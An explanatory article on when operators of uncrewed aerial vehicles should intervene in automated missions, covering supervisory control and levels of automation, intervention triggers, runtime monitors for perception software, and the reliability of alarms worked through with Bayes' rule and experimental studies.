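# When a UAV operator should intervene in an autonomous mission

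## What a UAV operator supervises and what counts as intervening

An uncrewed aerial vehicle (UAV) is an aircraft with no pilot on board, together with the software that flies it. Armed forces use UAVs for surveillance and strikes, and civilian users use them to survey crops, watch borders, track weather and help fight fires. Many can fly a whole mission without manual control. An operator on the ground is still responsible for the flight and must decide during it whether to look closer, wait, correct the aircraft or take control.

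The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of work that gave people "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". A UAV operator has this kind of job, and one of the few tasks left is deciding whether to intervene. Intervening here means taking any action that changes what the aircraft would otherwise have done, from a one-click veto to flying by hand.

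The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls a drone "autonomous" only if it can fly safely without a pilot intervening, even in unforeseen emergencies. EASA's *What is the difference between autonomous and automatic drone?* classes a drone that follows a route fixed before take-off as "automatic". The remote pilot of an automatic drone must be able to take control when something happens that the programming does not cover. Engineers and researchers use "autonomous" more loosely, for any mission the aircraft flies by itself while a person supervises, and this section uses the word in that looser sense.

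### One mission, from launch to landing

Suppose a power company sends a small fixed-wing UAV to photograph 40 kilometres of transmission line. Before launch, the operator tells the mission planner, a program on the ground computer, which towers to photograph, by when, and where the aircraft must not fly. The planner turns this into a list of waypoints, each with an altitude and a speed. The operator checks the route, sets what the aircraft should do if the radio link drops (for example, climb and return home), and approves the launch.

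From then on the flight software flies the aircraft. It holds the wings level, works the throttle and control surfaces, compares the aircraft's position with the route and turns at each waypoint. It triggers the camera over the line. The operator watches the track and the battery, checks whether the first pictures are sharp, and may answer a call from air traffic control. At the end the software flies the approach while the operator confirms that the landing strip is clear.

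Some systems put another layer of software between the operator and the autopilot. Dudek and Schulte's *Meaningful guidance of unmanned aerial vehicles in dynamic environments* describes a system in which the operator gives a task to a software agent. The agent carries it out through the aircraft's ordinary automation, such as the flight management system, and reports back. For example, the operator tells the agent to photograph a tower, and the agent works out the waypoints.

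*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni, Mercier and colleagues, 2007) sorts all this work into nested control loops. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft in stable flight. The next loop handles navigation, including waypoints, arrival times and areas to avoid. The outermost loop covers the mission and its payload, where someone has to interpret the sensor data and decide how to respond. Health monitoring (battery, engine, data link) runs alongside these loops, and the paper's diagram shows it with a dashed line because a busy person checks it only occasionally.

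The outer loops depend on the inner ones. An aircraft that cannot hold its attitude cannot follow its route or bring back pictures. But an operator who takes over the innermost loop and flies by hand has little attention left for the route and the mission. Cummings and colleagues cite numerous crashes of the Predator, a large US military UAV, as cases of operators getting these priorities wrong.

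In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (2005), Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan studied people supervising four simulated UAVs from a two-screen station. One screen held a map, a mission clock and a bar for planning and ordering actions. The other showed each aircraft's status, a running window of health messages, a chat box and a decision-support panel. A real station also shows the state of the communication link and usually some version of cockpit instruments.

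Unlike a pilot on board, the operator can't feel the aircraft move or catch things at the edge of vision. Much of the other information is behind menus. In *Autonomy Based Human-Vehicle Interface Standards for Remotely Operated Aircraft*, Olson and Wuennenberg warn of a "keyhole" effect, familiar from automated airliners. The information exists, but the operator has to know that it matters, remember which page holds it and retrieve it. They also report that people supervising automation scan their displays differently from people flying. Supervisors look where they expect a change, to confirm that it happened. If they miss an error when they check right after a command, it can be hard to catch later.

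### Supervisory control and the ten levels

This arrangement is generally called supervisory control. Automation does the task while a person sets goals, monitors and steps in when needed. The person interacts intermittently with a computer that controls the aircraft continuously. Thomas Sheridan, the engineer most closely associated with the idea, divided the person's role into five functions, which Mitchell and colleagues present as a cycle: plan the task, teach the plan to the computer, monitor what it does, intervene when the plan is complete or the computer needs help, and learn from the result.

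Teaching, in this sense, can mean just typing in waypoints. Monitoring is harder than it sounds, because a supervisor needs different information than a pilot does. A pilot flying by hand needs moment-to-moment attitude and airspeed, while a supervisor needs to know which mode the automation is in, what target it is trying to reach and whether it is getting there. Draper and van Breda, in their *Introduction* to a NATO group's work on uncrewed vehicles, expect that as vehicles gain more freedom to depart from the plan, the operator will also have to judge quickly whether the vehicle's choices were sound.

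The best-known scale for how much a person leaves to the computer comes from underwater robotics. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out its ten levels in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which dealt with remotely controlled vehicles and manipulators on the sea floor. The scale is now used in almost every field where people supervise machines.

| Level | What the computer does |
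|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and does everything |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it selects to do so |
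| 10 | Decides and does everything, ignoring the person |

Levels 5 and 6 matter most for UAVs. At level 5, called management by consent, the automation acts only after the operator approves. At level 6, called management by exception, it acts unless the operator objects. *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) traces the second term to factory management. It quotes Frederick Taylor's 1911 advice that a manager should see only condensed reports, with an assistant picking out the unusual results beforehand. Software later took over the task of picking out those results.

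Olson and Wuennenberg illustrate the difference with another aircraft on a collision course. Under consent, the UAV proposes a turn and waits for approval. The operator needs enough information and time to judge the turn, and a closing aircraft may not leave enough time. Under exception, the UAV turns without waiting, and the operator can countermand the turn afterwards. The operator no longer has to approve the turn in a hurry, but must recognise what the UAV is doing and why, and needs a way to stop it.

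Their version of management by exception lets the aircraft act before the operator can object, whereas level 6 on Sheridan's scale gives the operator a chance to veto the action first. Writers use the same name for both. The difference hardly matters for a camera setting, but it matters a great deal for a weapon or a steep descent near the ground, where an objection made after the action may come too late.

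Even the power to veto an action beforehand can offer little protection. Cummings and colleagues describe how the US Army's Patriot, a ground-based air-defence missile system, ran under management by exception during the Iraq war and gave its crews about 15 seconds to veto an engagement. It shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. The displays were confusing and often incorrect, and the crews lacked training on a very complex system.

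People in the field often describe an operator as "in the loop" when an action cannot go ahead without them, as under consent, and "on the loop" when it goes ahead while they watch and can stop it, as under exception. Olson and Wuennenberg use "out of the loop" differently, for operators who have become less aware of what the system is doing, which can happen even when they have full power of approval. Cummings and colleagues describe an experiment with uncrewed combat aircraft in which operators had to accept or reject each plan, and came to accept the usually correct proposals automatically.

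A UAV's level of automation also varies by task. A UAV may report its position with no human involvement but leave collision avoidance entirely to the operator, perhaps because operators don't trust the alarm. When Cummings and colleagues compared earlier studies of multiple-vehicle control, they had to give each study separate levels for flight control, navigation and the mission. Cummings later told a National Academies workshop that she found levels of automation "a very frustrating topic", and cautioned against fixing on the numbers. The levels are useful for describing who acts and who approves on a particular task, but they mean very little when applied to a whole aircraft, as in "a level 6 drone".

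### What the operator can do

Dekker and Woods distinguish deep interventions, which take much of the control away from the automation, from shallower ones that leave it mostly free. The operator of the power-line flight has seven options, which run roughly from shallow to deep:

1. Drill down, which means opening the detailed view of one aircraft or subsystem. The battery reading on the summary screen looks low, so the operator opens the voltages of the individual cells.
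2. Question the system. The route has bent to the east, and the operator asks for the reason; the display shows a newly closed block of airspace.
3. Veto. The planner proposes to skip three towers to save power. The operator rejects the change and the old plan stands.
4. Change a goal or a limit. The operator moves a waypoint, or raises the minimum altitude over a stretch of tall trees, and the autopilot flies to the new figure.
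5. Order a contingency action, a safe response set up in advance. With smoke drifting across the line, the operator sends the aircraft to a holding point, or home.
6. Lower the autonomy level. The planner has produced two poor detours in a row, so the operator switches it from rerouting by itself to asking first.
7. Fly manually. The automatic approach is drifting off the landing strip, and the operator takes the stick.

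Looking at more detailed information or asking questions does not count as intervening, because the aircraft carries on as before, but it does take time. Dekker and Woods recommend that the automation keep reporting how much effort it needs to hold its targets, so that the supervisor doesn't have to wait for an alarm and can look into a growing difficulty before the automation reaches its limits.

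The order is only rough because an intervention can take little control from the autopilot and still have large consequences. Sending the aircraft home ends the mission, even though the autopilot keeps flying the aircraft. Even moving one waypoint can have effects the operator did not intend. Olson and Wuennenberg note that on conventional aircraft a change to the horizontal route can upset the planned climb or descent, and they want UAV displays to highlight every change that an input will cause.

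Not every UAV offers all seven, either. At the time, the Predator had a remote pilot who flew it with stick and rudder. Global Hawk, a high-flying surveillance aircraft, allowed only limited manual control, so its operator had to make most corrections by giving the automation new instructions. Pilots of highly automated airliners have found that awkward to do in flight. Transferring control between the software and a person, in either direction, also causes difficulties.

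### Anomaly and exception

Something unusual on the screen is not yet a reason to use any of these options. Dekker and Woods distinguish anomalies from exceptions, which they say writing on supervisory control had blurred. An anomaly is behaviour in the supervised process that departs from the standard or from what people expected. An exception is a judgement about how well others are handling a developing situation, or will handle it. Dekker and Woods had air traffic controllers and flight crews in mind, but with a UAV, the "other" is mainly the flight software.

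On the power-line flight, a gust might push the aircraft 20 metres off its track. If the autopilot banks into the wind and the error shrinks to 12 metres and then to 5, the deviation is an anomaly that the automation is handling. It is an exception if the autopilot banks as far as its limits allow and the error still grows to 30 metres and then 45, towards the wires.

The definition also covers an aircraft that is still holding its track but using nearly all of its available bank angle, with stronger wind forecast over the next ridge. An operator who expects the autopilot to reach its bank limit is already making a judgement of exception, because that judgement covers what the automation will be able to do as well as what it is doing now.

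A simple alarm cannot distinguish these cases. If it is set to sound at 20 metres off track, it sounds for both the harmless gust and the dangerous one, but not while the aircraft struggles towards the ridge. Software can measure a deviation fairly easily, but Dekker and Woods say it is much more difficult to take into account how well another agent's efforts will resolve the trouble. They expect that human supervisors will often have to follow the situation themselves.

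Intervening in an anomaly can also do harm, because a manual correction may work against one the autopilot is already making. Uncertainty about this can make people wait too long to intervene. Dekker and Woods cite a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants, where supervisors could see little of what the controls were doing. The supervisors were unsure how their own actions would interfere with the automatic compensation, so they frequently let anomalies escalate.

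The ten levels describe the possible arrangements between a person and a machine, but Dekker and Woods object that they leave out how the person should decide when to move from one level to another, or when to back off. In Sheridan's own account, the supervisor judges when automatic control will "cease to be satisfactory", but he doesn't define "satisfactory". Even air traffic controllers, given a simulated emergency by Dekker and Woods, could not agree on when, how widely or how deeply to intervene. A UAV operator faces the same choice when the aircraft meets a gust, runs low on battery or takes a strange detour, and has to start from whatever signs the aircraft and the ground station provide.

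## Signs that an intervention may be needed

A trigger is an event, reading or observation that suggests the flight may be going wrong and leads the operator to consider intervening. Examples include a low-voltage warning, a bank of cloud ahead of the aircraft, or a map position that no longer matches the camera picture. Either software or a person may detect a trigger first, and the warning time ranges from hours to a few seconds.

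### Eighteen events recalled by pilots

For *Avoiding automation surprise* (2025), Grindley, Phillips and colleagues interviewed nine pilots of medium and large UAVs about real interventions. Each pilot described one event in which they had intervened in highly automated flight and another in which the system had intervened or signalled that the crew needed to. Five of the pilots were serving in the Royal Air Force and four flew for companies. They averaged 527 hours on UAVs of this size, and all had flown fixed-wing aircraft beyond visual line of sight.

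The interviews followed a method called T-SWARM, which is based on a psychological model of how people take in a situation. In this model, what people already know guides where they look, and what they find changes what they know and do next. The interviewer therefore asked what the pilot knew, expected and did, and what information was available at the time, with extra questions about trust in the aircraft. Each event took about 40 minutes to discuss. One researcher then sorted the pilots' remarks into the method's categories, and a second independently sorted about a tenth of them. Their agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.51, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

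| Who started the intervention | What happened | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Avoided bad weather that had developed | 3 |
| Pilot | Dealt with a failure the system had not yet reported | 3 |
| Pilot | Corrected an input error | 2 |
| Pilot | Avoided other air traffic | 1 |
| System | Air-data sensor failure | 4 |
| System | Generator failure | 1 |
| System | Engine failure | 1 |
| System | Battery sensor failure | 1 |
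| System | Failure of an inertial unit, which senses motion and rotation | 1 |
| System | Communications link failure | 1 |

All nine of the system's interventions concerned the aircraft's equipment or its radio link. In these accounts, the pilots dealt with weather, traffic and mistaken commands on their own initiative. They also acted before the system did in three equipment failures. One pilot said of such a case that the crew "didn't receive a warning, which was weird".

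The split between pilot and system is equal because the researchers asked everyone for one event of each type, so it doesn't show how often people or software notice first. Nine events are also too few to show how common each trigger is. The pilots chose what to recall, and the researchers asked only for events that had not ended in a crash, so cases where nobody noticed in time are missing. More than half of the interviews were with crews of the Reaper, a large military UAV, so someone flying a small quadcopter over a building site may meet a different mix of events.

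### The kinds of trigger

Software handles signs about aircraft health better than any other kind. Sensors measure battery voltage, motor output, engine temperature, oil pressure and vibration, and a warning appears when a reading passes its limit. *Avoiding automation surprise* reports four failures of air-data sensors, which use air pressure to measure airspeed and height. When one of these sensors fails, the pilot also has to work out which other readings are still good. One pilot recalled asking during a failure, "What's lying to me? What's not lying to me?"

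According to *TGTV* (2026), a paper on finding anomalies in UAV sensor data, most flight faults develop over time, but it is hard to tell when they begin. The first warning a pilot sees can therefore come very late. UKNIP's *Police Drone Plunges 380ft onto Residential Street in Nottinghamshire* (2026) describes a police quadcopter that had been flying for just over four minutes when its controller displayed an instruction to land and check the sleeves that lock its motor arms. The pilot turned it back at once. Nine seconds later more warnings appeared, and the aircraft began to spin and fell into the street.

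British accident investigators found that one arm of a police UAV had folded because it was not properly locked. The police checklist did not include checking the locks before every flight, so the best chance of noticing the fault had passed before take-off. Vibration might reveal some mechanical damage earlier. *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (2026) compares ways to detect damaged propellers from motion readings taken hundreds of times a second, but its two sets of real flight data are small, and one covers just 18 flights.

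Navigation faults can be harder to see because the autopilot cannot measure its position directly. It estimates it from satellite positioning, motion sensors, air pressure and sometimes cameras. *UAV-SEAD* (Kabaoglu and Sariel, 2026) collects 1,396 real flight logs, more than 52 hours in all, to study how that estimate goes wrong. The estimate can jump, for example after a satellite-positioning glitch, jitter rapidly because of sensor noise or poor tuning, or drift slowly from the true value because of a badly calibrated sensor.

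The software can easily detect a 50-metre jump in position, and the operator can easily see it on the map. Drift can continue for a long time while each reading looks reasonable, and the operator may notice it first, perhaps because the camera shows a field where the map shows a road. Kabaoglu and Sariel flew mostly indoors and had satellite positions for only about four and a half hours of flight, so their logs are a better guide to the forms these errors take than to how often they occur outdoors.

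The ground station can measure the communications link's signal strength, its delay and the age of the last message, and it usually detects trouble before the operator does. The operator gets some warning when the signal fades with distance, but none when a hill cuts it off, and by then can't send a correction. A half-working link can also mislead the operator, because the flight appears steady when the screen keeps showing the last values it received. Pilots in Grindley and colleagues' study said that stale data was easy to overlook and could stop them from detecting a threat.

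Weather usually gives the longest warning. The aircraft can measure the wind it is flying through, but the operator has the forecast, the radar picture and reports from other crews. A forecast front may be hours away, but fog forming over the landing strip may leave only minutes to act.

An approaching aircraft is a sign that the operator may need to intervene quickly. If a UAV flying at 40 metres per second meets a light aircraft coming the other way at 60, they close at 100 metres per second. An operator who sees the other aircraft on a traffic display at five kilometres has 50 seconds before the two meet. Air traffic control or an alarm may alert the operator first, but an aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position may not appear on the display.

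Operator input errors are hard for software to catch because the aircraft is following its instructions. Often the first sign is that the aircraft does something the operator didn't expect, such as descending when it should stay level. The operator may have made the error much earlier. FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) reports the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) findings on a 2024 holiday show in which a drone struck and severely injured a seven-year-old boy.

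The show's flight area was 59 feet out of position, which brought it closer to the spectators, and the pilot had not updated the geofence, the virtual boundary meant to contain the drones. He could have found both errors before launch. The drone that hit the boy was in the air for less than a minute, so there was very little time to intervene once the show began. The pilot continued the show after losing control of 43 drones. He later told investigators that another five or ten minutes and one more run through the checklist would have made the difference.

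Some changes on the ground or in the mission itself will not show up in any reading from the aircraft. The customer may no longer need the pictures, the authorities may close a block of airspace, or a new obstacle may go up. Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane* describes how a mobile crane arrived at a site in Tolleson, Arizona, at 5.30 one morning in October 2025 and was standing by 8.00. An Amazon delivery drone flew into it at 9.49. The crane operator stopped work and was examining the strike when a second drone hit the crane, at about 9.58 according to the NTSB (2025).

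A map made the day before would not have shown that crane, but a person watching the site could have seen it about two hours before the first collision. The loss of the first drone was another sign, nine minutes before the second collision. Amazon told CNN that it had found no fault in the drones or their technology, but DroneDJ reports that the company added "enhanced visual landscape inspections" to look for obstructions such as cranes. *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable* (Betz, 2026) reports that another Amazon drone hit power lines and a garage near Detroit in November 2026. Federal regulators have opened an investigation into that crash.

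### Monitors for unfamiliar conditions

Perception software, which finds runways, people or obstacles in camera images, learns from example images and may do badly on scenes unlike them, so an unfamiliar scene is a sign that the operator may need to intervene. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) gives the example of a search-and-rescue UAV that learned from one set of coastal images and then flies over coasts that look different. The software still produces an answer, often with high confidence, so the operator may see a neat box drawn around the wrong thing.

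Engineers are trying to catch this with runtime monitors, programs that check the perception software during flight. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts these monitors into three types and tests all three on software that finds a runway during landing.

- An operating-conditions monitor checks whether the aircraft is somewhere the software was designed to work. In this test it compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the limits of a normal approach.
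- An unfamiliar-input monitor compares the image with the training images. Here it measured brightness, colour saturation, the amount of detail and the number of edges, and rejected an image if any value was extreme.
- A model-behaviour monitor looks inside the perception software. It compared the network's internal values with those it had recorded when the network found runways correctly.

The runway software made an error on about 20% of 2,212 synthetic test images. With all three monitors running, the system caught about half of those errors, but it also rejected nearly four in ten of the software's correct answers (31% of all images). With false alarms at that rate, an operator might soon stop paying attention. Dario and colleagues conclude that the system still rejects too many correct answers for safety-critical use.

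They then degraded the images with fog, blur, noise and changes in brightness. Under the heaviest noise, the unfamiliar-input monitor missed no errors, but only because it rejected every image. Under a moderate frosted-glass blur, it caught only about a sixth of the errors, because the blur badly impaired the runway software without much changing the four properties the monitor measured.

A narrower check can work well on the error it targets. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a monitor that tests whether the runway points found in an image are consistent with one another. When the researchers put some of the points 184 metres from their true positions, the monitor's score separated the false cases from the normal ones. These errors were large and artificial, and a subtler mistake in a real approach could be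 harder to separate.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a 2025 survey, recommends monitoring the sensor data, the surroundings, the flow of data through the system, and the model's delays and outputs, as well as the image. It also recommends checks over different periods of time, because a lighting failure changes a scene instantly while growing crops change it over weeks. On a UAV, this kind of monitor may give the first sign that the perception software is facing conditions unlike those it was trained on, though during a landing approach the operator may have only seconds to respond.

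### Why a fixed list misses cases

Setting an alarm limit for each trigger works for a hot engine, but it fails when the readings are normal individually and inconsistent with each other. Kabaoglu and Sariel argue that detection systems have to consider the sensors together, since a faulty reading can look normal when checked alone. They give the example of a UAV that gains height while its thrust is falling. Neither reading need break a limit, but under normal flight conditions the two contradict each other.

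A list of triggers also depends on which anomalies its writers have already seen. Kabaoglu and Sariel note that it may take hundreds of flights to encounter a single natural anomaly, and deliberately recreating one can be dangerous. Even a listed trigger may give the operator little guidance on what to do.

*Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems* (Cook and Smallman, 2013) describes an alert that appears when a Reaper is not close to its assigned altitude. Sometimes the aircraft is temporarily giving priority to speed and will return to its altitude without help. At other times the speed lever on the ground is not fully forward, and the aircraft won't correct itself. The pilot has to check several other displays to find out which. In Dekker and Woods's terms, the first case is an anomaly that the automation is handling, and the second is an exception.

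Cook and Smallman interviewed 27 experts on uncrewed vehicles. Six helped draw up a chart of what operators monitor, detect, assess and decide during a mission. Another 13, from a commercial UAV company, then marked which of these tasks people did and which automation did, and how the tasks should be divided in about 20 years. Finally, eight Air Force trainers discussed what they would need to know from software that detects anomalies.

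The chart covers the vehicle, its surroundings, its sensors, the crew and the mission, so the signs can include a tired sensor operator or a customer who is getting poor pictures, as well as a falling oil level. After detecting a problem, the operator asks "can I fix it?" and "should I fix it?" The answers depend on the problem's severity, how far the situation differs from what was expected, and the time left to finish the mission. The operator also weighs the risk of continuing with the plan against the risk of changing it.

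The experts, interviewed in 2012, said that people did nearly all of this work unaided. They expected automation to take over much of the detecting and assessing, but wanted more human involvement in choosing what to do. The trainers wanted a future anomaly detector to show the type and severity of a problem immediately, but were willing to look up finer details, such as exactly how long the problem had lasted.

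Cook and Smallman call the usual way of working reactive, because the operator starts to investigate when an alert sounds. They argue for proactive monitoring, in which the operator looks for readings that are starting to drift from normal while there is still time to diagnose the cause. Operators were already trying to do this with poor tools. Some wrote starting values on their screens with dry-erase markers so they could tell later whether a number had changed.

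More than a decade later, Grindley and colleagues heard similar complaints in their interviews. They kept the four categories that came up most often and linked eleven recommendations to them.

| Factor | Mentions | What pilots reported | What Grindley and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display indications | 215 | The screen is often the only source of information, and problems below the alarm limit are hard to spot | Clear, accurate and timely displays that show trends and changes; sound or touch cues as well |
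| UAV status | 197 | They noticed trouble when the aircraft did something they didn't expect; some doubted it would cope with a fault | Training on how the automation responds as failures get worse; research into social and cultural influences on trust |
| Technological conditions | 131 | Old or wrong data was easy to miss, safe limits had to be remembered, and some vital readings were badly placed | Warnings about stale or incorrect data; safe limits shown on screen; vital readings placed where the pilot looks |
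| System monitoring | 107 | They could miss a change if they looked away, and constant watching was tiring | Training on cues and gradual changes as well as set emergencies; systems and procedures that allow for fatigue |

The counts show what pilots talked about, which isn't necessarily what affected their flights. Still, the complaints about displays agree with the older interviews, and they point to a problem with showing only the current number. An operator who reads 74 can't tell whether the value has been 74 all day or was 90 ten minutes ago, but can see this at a glance on a graph.

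Sound could help too. Some pilots had worked close to the aircraft as safety pilots and could hear a change in the engine before deciding what to do, but operators at a distant ground station can't hear it. Grindley and colleagues found no published research on whether adding system sounds would help UAV operators detect errors, so the recommendation to add them is reasonable but untested.

Until displays improve, the operator has to do much of the active search. On the power-line flight, this could mean comparing the battery level with the level expected at the current tower, checking the camera view against the map, and asking the ground crew whether anything new, such as a crane, has gone up along the route. The operator can do all of this without waiting for an alarm, but it is difficult to keep up through hours of quiet flight. The pilots told Grindley and colleagues that their monitoring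 could drop off with fatigue and then increase quickly once an event caught their attention.

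## How far to believe a warning

Monitors sometimes give warnings when the aircraft is healthy and sometimes miss faults. How seriously the operator should take a warning depends largely on how good the monitor is, but the rarity of the fault can matter just as much.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

A monitor that can only warn or stay silent has four possible outcomes. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) names them using terms from signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from background noise.

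| | Fault present | No fault |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor warns | Hit | False alarm |
| Monitor stays silent | Miss | Correct rejection |

Most monitors compare a reading with a threshold. Suppose a UAV has two estimates of its position and warns when they differ by more than five metres. If an engineer lowers the threshold to three metres, the monitor catches more real faults but also gives more false alarms from harmless jitter. Raising the threshold has the opposite effect. To reduce both missed faults and false alarms, the engineer needs a better sensor or a better way of processing its readings.

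Signal detection theory therefore measures a monitor's sensitivity separately from its threshold. Sensitivity is written d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts each rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A monitor that warns equally often with and without a fault has a d′ of 0. One that catches 84% of faults and gives false alarms on 16% of healthy flights has a d′ of about 2.

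Designers usually set the alarm threshold low because they assume that a miss is worse than a false alarm, according to Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007). When the hazard is rare, a low threshold means that a large share of the alarms are false. The paper cites air traffic systems that predict conflicts between aircraft, where well over half of the alarms may be false.

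### A warning 480 metres from a mast

Suppose an inspection UAV is flying towards a mast when a monitor warns that its position estimate may be wrong. If the warning is true, the aircraft could hit the mast. The figures in this example are assumed, and a leg is the stretch of the route between two waypoints.

| Quantity | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Speed of the UAV | 12 m/s |
| Distance to the mast when the warning appears | 480 m |
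| Legs of this kind with a position fault | 1% |
| Faulty legs on which the monitor warns | 95% |
| Healthy legs on which the monitor warns | 4% |
| Chance that a camera check gives the right answer, fault or no fault | 90% |

Out of 10,000 such legs, 100 have a fault, and the monitor warns on 95 of them. It also warns on 4% of the 9,900 healthy legs, which makes 396 false alarms. The operators therefore see 491 warnings, and 95 of them, or about 19%, come from real faults.

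This is a good monitor, with a d′ of about 3.4, but four out of five of its warnings are false because there are 99 healthy legs for every faulty one.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer without the counting. To find the chance of a fault once a warning has appeared, divide the chance of a true warning by the chance of any warning, true or false. In symbols, where the vertical bar means "given":

P(fault | warning) = P(warning | fault) × P(fault) ÷ P(warning)

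= (0.95 × 0.01) ÷ (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.04 × 0.99)

= 0.0095 ÷ 0.0491 ≈ 0.19

The formula also shows that reducing false alarms would help more than catching more faults. If the monitor caught every fault, the chance that a warning was true would rise only from 19% to 20%. If it kept its 95% hit rate but gave false alarms on 0.4% of healthy legs instead of 4%, the chance would rise to 71%.

The share of legs with a fault, called the base rate, matters just as much. If the mast stood near a known source of satellite interference and 10% of legs there had a position fault, a warning from the same monitor would be correct about 73% of the time. An operator who knows the site may therefore have good reason to believe a warning that a colleague elsewhere would doubt.

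Silence from the monitor is much more dependable than a warning. In 10,000 legs, the monitor stays silent on 9,509, and five of those have a fault, so a silent leg has about a 1 in 1,900 chance of a hidden fault.

A 19% chance of a fault is far higher than the 1% the operator started with, but whether it is enough to act on depends on how serious each kind of mistake would be. The operator can also look for more evidence, for example by comparing the camera view with the map. The easiest way to include this evidence is to use odds, the chance of a fault divided by the chance of no fault. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by how many times more likely that evidence is with a fault than without one.

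- Before the warning, the odds are 1 to 99.
- The warning is 0.95 ÷ 0.04, or about 24, times as likely with a fault. The odds become 0.24 to 1, which is a 19% chance.
- If the camera check points to a fault, it multiplies the odds by 0.90 ÷ 0.10, or 9. They become 2.16 to 1, a chance of about 68%.
- If the camera check finds nothing wrong, it divides the odds by 9 instead. They fall to 0.027 to 1, a chance of about 2.6%.

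So even a reassuring picture leaves the chance of a fault higher than it was before the warning.

Multiplying the odds in this way assumes that the camera check and the monitor don't tend to make mistakes on the same legs. They might if the monitor also uses the camera to estimate position, because low sun could then both cause a false warning and make the picture look wrong to the operator. If the check always repeated the monitor's mistake, it would add nothing and the chance would stay at 19%. A check against something separate, such as a ground observer's view of the aircraft, is more useful.

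### How operators respond to imperfect alarms

Operators learn from experience how much to trust an alarm, and few will work through Bayes' rule during a flight. Experiments have measured how this learned trust affects their work.

Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, ran two experiments with 32 and 24 participants, some of them licensed pilots. The participants flew a simulated UAV through a series of mission legs while searching for targets and monitoring its system gauges with an imperfect alarm. Dixon and Wickens used Meyer's earlier distinction between compliance, which is how readily a person responds when the alarm sounds, and reliance, which is how far the person trusts its silence and gets on with other work.

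When alarm reliability was low, false alarms were associated with poorer handling of system failures, and misses with poorer performance on the other tasks. Dixon and Wickens concluded that false alarms mainly reduce compliance and misses mainly reduce reliance, and that the two effects are fairly independent.

Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, used eye tracking to see where this happens. They divided 39 student pilots among four conditions: no alarm, a perfect alarm, and two alarms that were 60% reliable. Over ten system failures, one unreliable alarm gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while the other gave one false alarm and missed three failures. The pilots knew which kind of mistake to expect, but not how often.

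| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | 60% reliable, mostly false alarms | 60% reliable, mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Response time when busy | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Share of gaze on the gauges in quiet periods | 13% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Ground targets found in quiet periods | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

When they were busy, pilots whose alarm was prone to either false alarms or misses did worse than pilots with no alarm. Those who expected false alarms took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert, compared with 4.5 seconds for those with the perfect alarm, and then spent about seven more seconds checking that the failure was real. Pilots who expected misses looked within four seconds of an alert, but in quiet periods they kept checking the gauges and tended to find fewer targets.

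Every group caught every failure in quiet periods, so a poor alarm made pilots miss failures only when they were busy, which is when an alarm should help most. The drop from 92% to 42% is large, but each group had only about ten pilots, and each pilot saw ten failures. The differences in the number of targets found were only marginally significant.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley wanted a clearer test, so they gave 32 students a simpler task with many more alarm errors. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting cursor on target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The task did not simulate a UAV. A failure occurred in half of the 80 scored trials. One alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 healthy trials. Another never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

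Students whose alarm often sounded falsely took an average of 1.91 seconds to report a failure, compared with 0.88 seconds for those whose alarm often missed failures and 0.82 seconds for those with no alarm. The false-alarm group was also worse at telling failures from normal readings. More surprisingly, their joystick work suffered even while the alarm was silent, although it never missed a failure and they could have trusted its silence completely. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms hurt both compliance and reliance, which weakens the earlier claim that the two are independent.

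They offer several possible explanations. Frequent alarms interrupt people, and a false alarm is much more noticeable than a miss, so false alarms may lower trust in the whole system. The students may also have been checking the gauge to prepare for the next alert.

An alarm that sounds on 80% of healthy trials is extreme, and milder cases don't always do this damage. Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots do a tracking task while watching a cockpit display for approaching aircraft. The display's alerts had equal numbers of misses and false alarms in one experiment, and four times as many false alarms as misses in the other. With more false alarms, the pilots complied less but judged conflicts more accurately and tracked better. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that a higher rate of false alarms was justified because misses seemed to do more harm. However, Colcombe's dissertation reports poorer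 tracking and memory when false alarms increased.

The share of alarms that were true may explain part of the difference. In Wickens and Colcombe's experiment with more false alarms, about 72% of the simple on-off alerts were true, compared with 56% for the alarm that sounded on most healthy trials. On the flight towards the mast, only 19% of warnings are true. An operator who meets that many false warnings may respond even more slowly, though neither experiment tested a share that low.

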